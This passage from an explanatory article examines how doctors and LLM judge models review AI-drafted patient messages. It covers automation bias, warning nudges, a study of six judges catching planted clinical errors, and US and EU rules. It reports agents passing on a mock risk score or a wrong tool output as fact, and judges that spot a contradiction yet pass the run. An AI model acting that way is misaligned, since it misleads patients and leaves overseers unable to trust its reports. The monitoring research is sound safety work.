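The evidence available to the reviewer probably explains much of this gap. Someone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording or with what they remember saying. A reviewer who sees only a fluent statement about a patient has to know the truth already or look it up. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, who often said they relied on their own knowledge to notice errors. Some also said working alone made it more tempting to accept an answer.

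To catch the mock score, the reviewer would have to notice that something was missing. *For the record* points out that this makes omissions especially hard to spot. A doctor who reads that a 60-year-old smoker has a high risk of heart disease would probably agree, and would have no reason to ask whether the tool was real.

### What could help reviewers

A warning about a specific case seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another randomised trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval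 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the warning worked, because the physicians saw all of it together. The traffic light may also work less well in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. Models often share errors that arise naturally, and a green light would then make a wrong answer look reliable.

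The evidence for a general warning is weaker. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't received one. These self-reports don't prove that participants identified the errors correctly, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

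Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. A clinic could ask doctors to record their own judgement first, at least on how urgent the problem is, because most of the dangerous drafts in the Boston study were wrong about urgency.

Checking drafts against the original record would use up the little time they save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in one study, which implies that a reply takes just under five minutes. Opening the record to check one value could take longer than 20 seconds. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts could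 add editing work.

Better drafts may make careful review less likely, because a doctor who has approved 50 good drafts in a row can find it hard to read the next one with suspicion. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while those from a hospital-managed system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39. The clinicians also thought the hospital system's drafts needed less editing, but the study didn't establish that the drafts were safe.

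Developers could make checking quicker by placing the evidence beside each claim. This invented screen covers three sentences from a draft:

| Sentence in the draft | Value behind it | Source, time and status | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a high risk of heart disease." | 0.82 | Risk tool, today, MOCK | Block: no real value |
| "You don't take blood thinners." | None listed | Medication list, three months old | Conflict: yesterday's letter mentions one |
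| "Your potassium was normal yesterday." | 4.1 mmol/L | Hospital laboratory, yesterday 07:40, final | None |

The program can fill in the source, time and status from its log and apply the first flag without judgement. The second flag is harder because the program must detect that two documents disagree. None of these trials tested such a screen with human reviewers, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess.

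Clinics could also send doctors fewer drafts. Doctors don't need to review messages that only confirm an appointment, and agents shouldn't write messages based on mock values at all. Doctors would then have more time for replies that need medical judgement.

### Whether a model can replace the reviewer

Another option is to have a second model check the agent's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of agents in a simulated hospital record system. The study used 193 correct runs (137 by agents and 56 scripted) and 416 faulty copies, each with one planted clinical error, such as a wrong patient, a dose ten times too large or small, or a skipped laboratory check.

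A judge that flags everything will catch every error, so detection alone is a poor measure. Ghafouri compares each faulty run with its correct original:

Δ = P(judge flags the faulty run) − P(judge flags the correct run)

A judge that flags 90% of the faulty runs and 60% of the correct ones has a Δ of 0.30. If the judge receives identical text for faulty and correct runs, its expected Δ is 0, however capable it is.

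The table shows how the results changed with the evidence available to the judges. All four rows use the same instruction, to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, error doesn't change the answer | Δ, error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
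| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Model judges that saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, even when the error changed the answer, because a wrong value looks as plausible as a right one if there is nothing to compare it with. A patient who reads an app's reply is in the same position, and so is a doctor who approves a draft without opening the record. The judges' results are the best evidence here for showing reviewers the source values, although human reviewers may benefit less than models.

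When the judges had all the evidence, they were good at detecting some kinds of error and poor at detecting others. The next table compares the majority verdict of the six judges with that of a rule-based checker, an ordinary program with access to the full record.

| Planted error | Found by the checker | Found by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too large or small | 100% | 100% |
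| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as done but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker program and the majority of the judge models found 97% of the errors. They work well together because the checker is reliable on anything it has a rule for, while the judges can detect a wrong unit or code without a rule.

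The judges were worst at catching the error that matters most in text sent to patients, a value that contradicts the record. Patients would read and believe such values, and most judges missed about two thirds of them. Seeing the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at this, perhaps because it made the wrong value seem justified. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts that wrongly called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had identified the contradiction but passed the run anyway, much as agents often identify a wrong tool output and still repeat it.

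Medical training didn't make the judges more reliable. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the general model Gemma 3 27B, missed none given the same evidence. Nine cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but missing any tenfold overdose is concerning in a safety reviewer.

A judge could still reduce the number of runs a person has to read. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. At a detection rate of 85%, 1,000 runs would produce about 34 warnings, of which eight or nine would be real, and the judge would miss one or two faulty runs. The doctor could more realistically read 34 runs carefully than 1,000, but would have to be told that most warnings are false and that a run without a warning may still be wrong.

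The study used short tasks in one test system, and no clinician reviewed its ratings of how harmful each error could be. It also assumed the record system's responses were correct. None of the eight errors was a wrong tool output, so the results don't show whether a judge would flag one. A judge that compared "your risk score is 0.82" with the tool output would find that they match. It would catch the problem only if it also saw the word "mock" and treated that as a reason to reject the reply.

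### What the law requires

Three sets of rules bear on such a reply, and none of them deals specifically with simulated values.

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. A health facility, clinic or doctor's practice that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message and explain how to reach a person. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health provider has read and reviewed the message. An app run by a technology company may fall outside the law.

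The patient would learn from the notice that AI wrote the reply, but not that the mock score behind it was a placeholder. The exemption also depends on reviewers catching errors. If a hurried doctor approves the reply, the patient gets the same false statement without the notice.

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To be exempt, software must support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the FDA may regulate it as a device, depending on its purpose and risk.

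This could stop a mock score indirectly. A developer who needed FDA clearance for a heart-risk tool would have to show that it performs as claimed, which a placeholder can't do. But clearing the finished tool wouldn't by itself prevent someone from connecting the test version by mistake.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, and the article mentions automation bias. It doesn't require a clinician to approve every message. The oversight requirement is due to take effect on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, and on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

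A reviewer is unlikely to interpret 0.82 correctly without knowing it is a mock value, so hiding that status would seem to conflict with Article 14 if the app counted as high-risk. This is an inference from a general duty, and a developer would still have to choose to display the status field.

Under a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted by Ashoo). This gives doctors a reason to check the AI's text, but it doesn't give them the tool output to check it against, and it does little for a patient whose app never involved a doctor.
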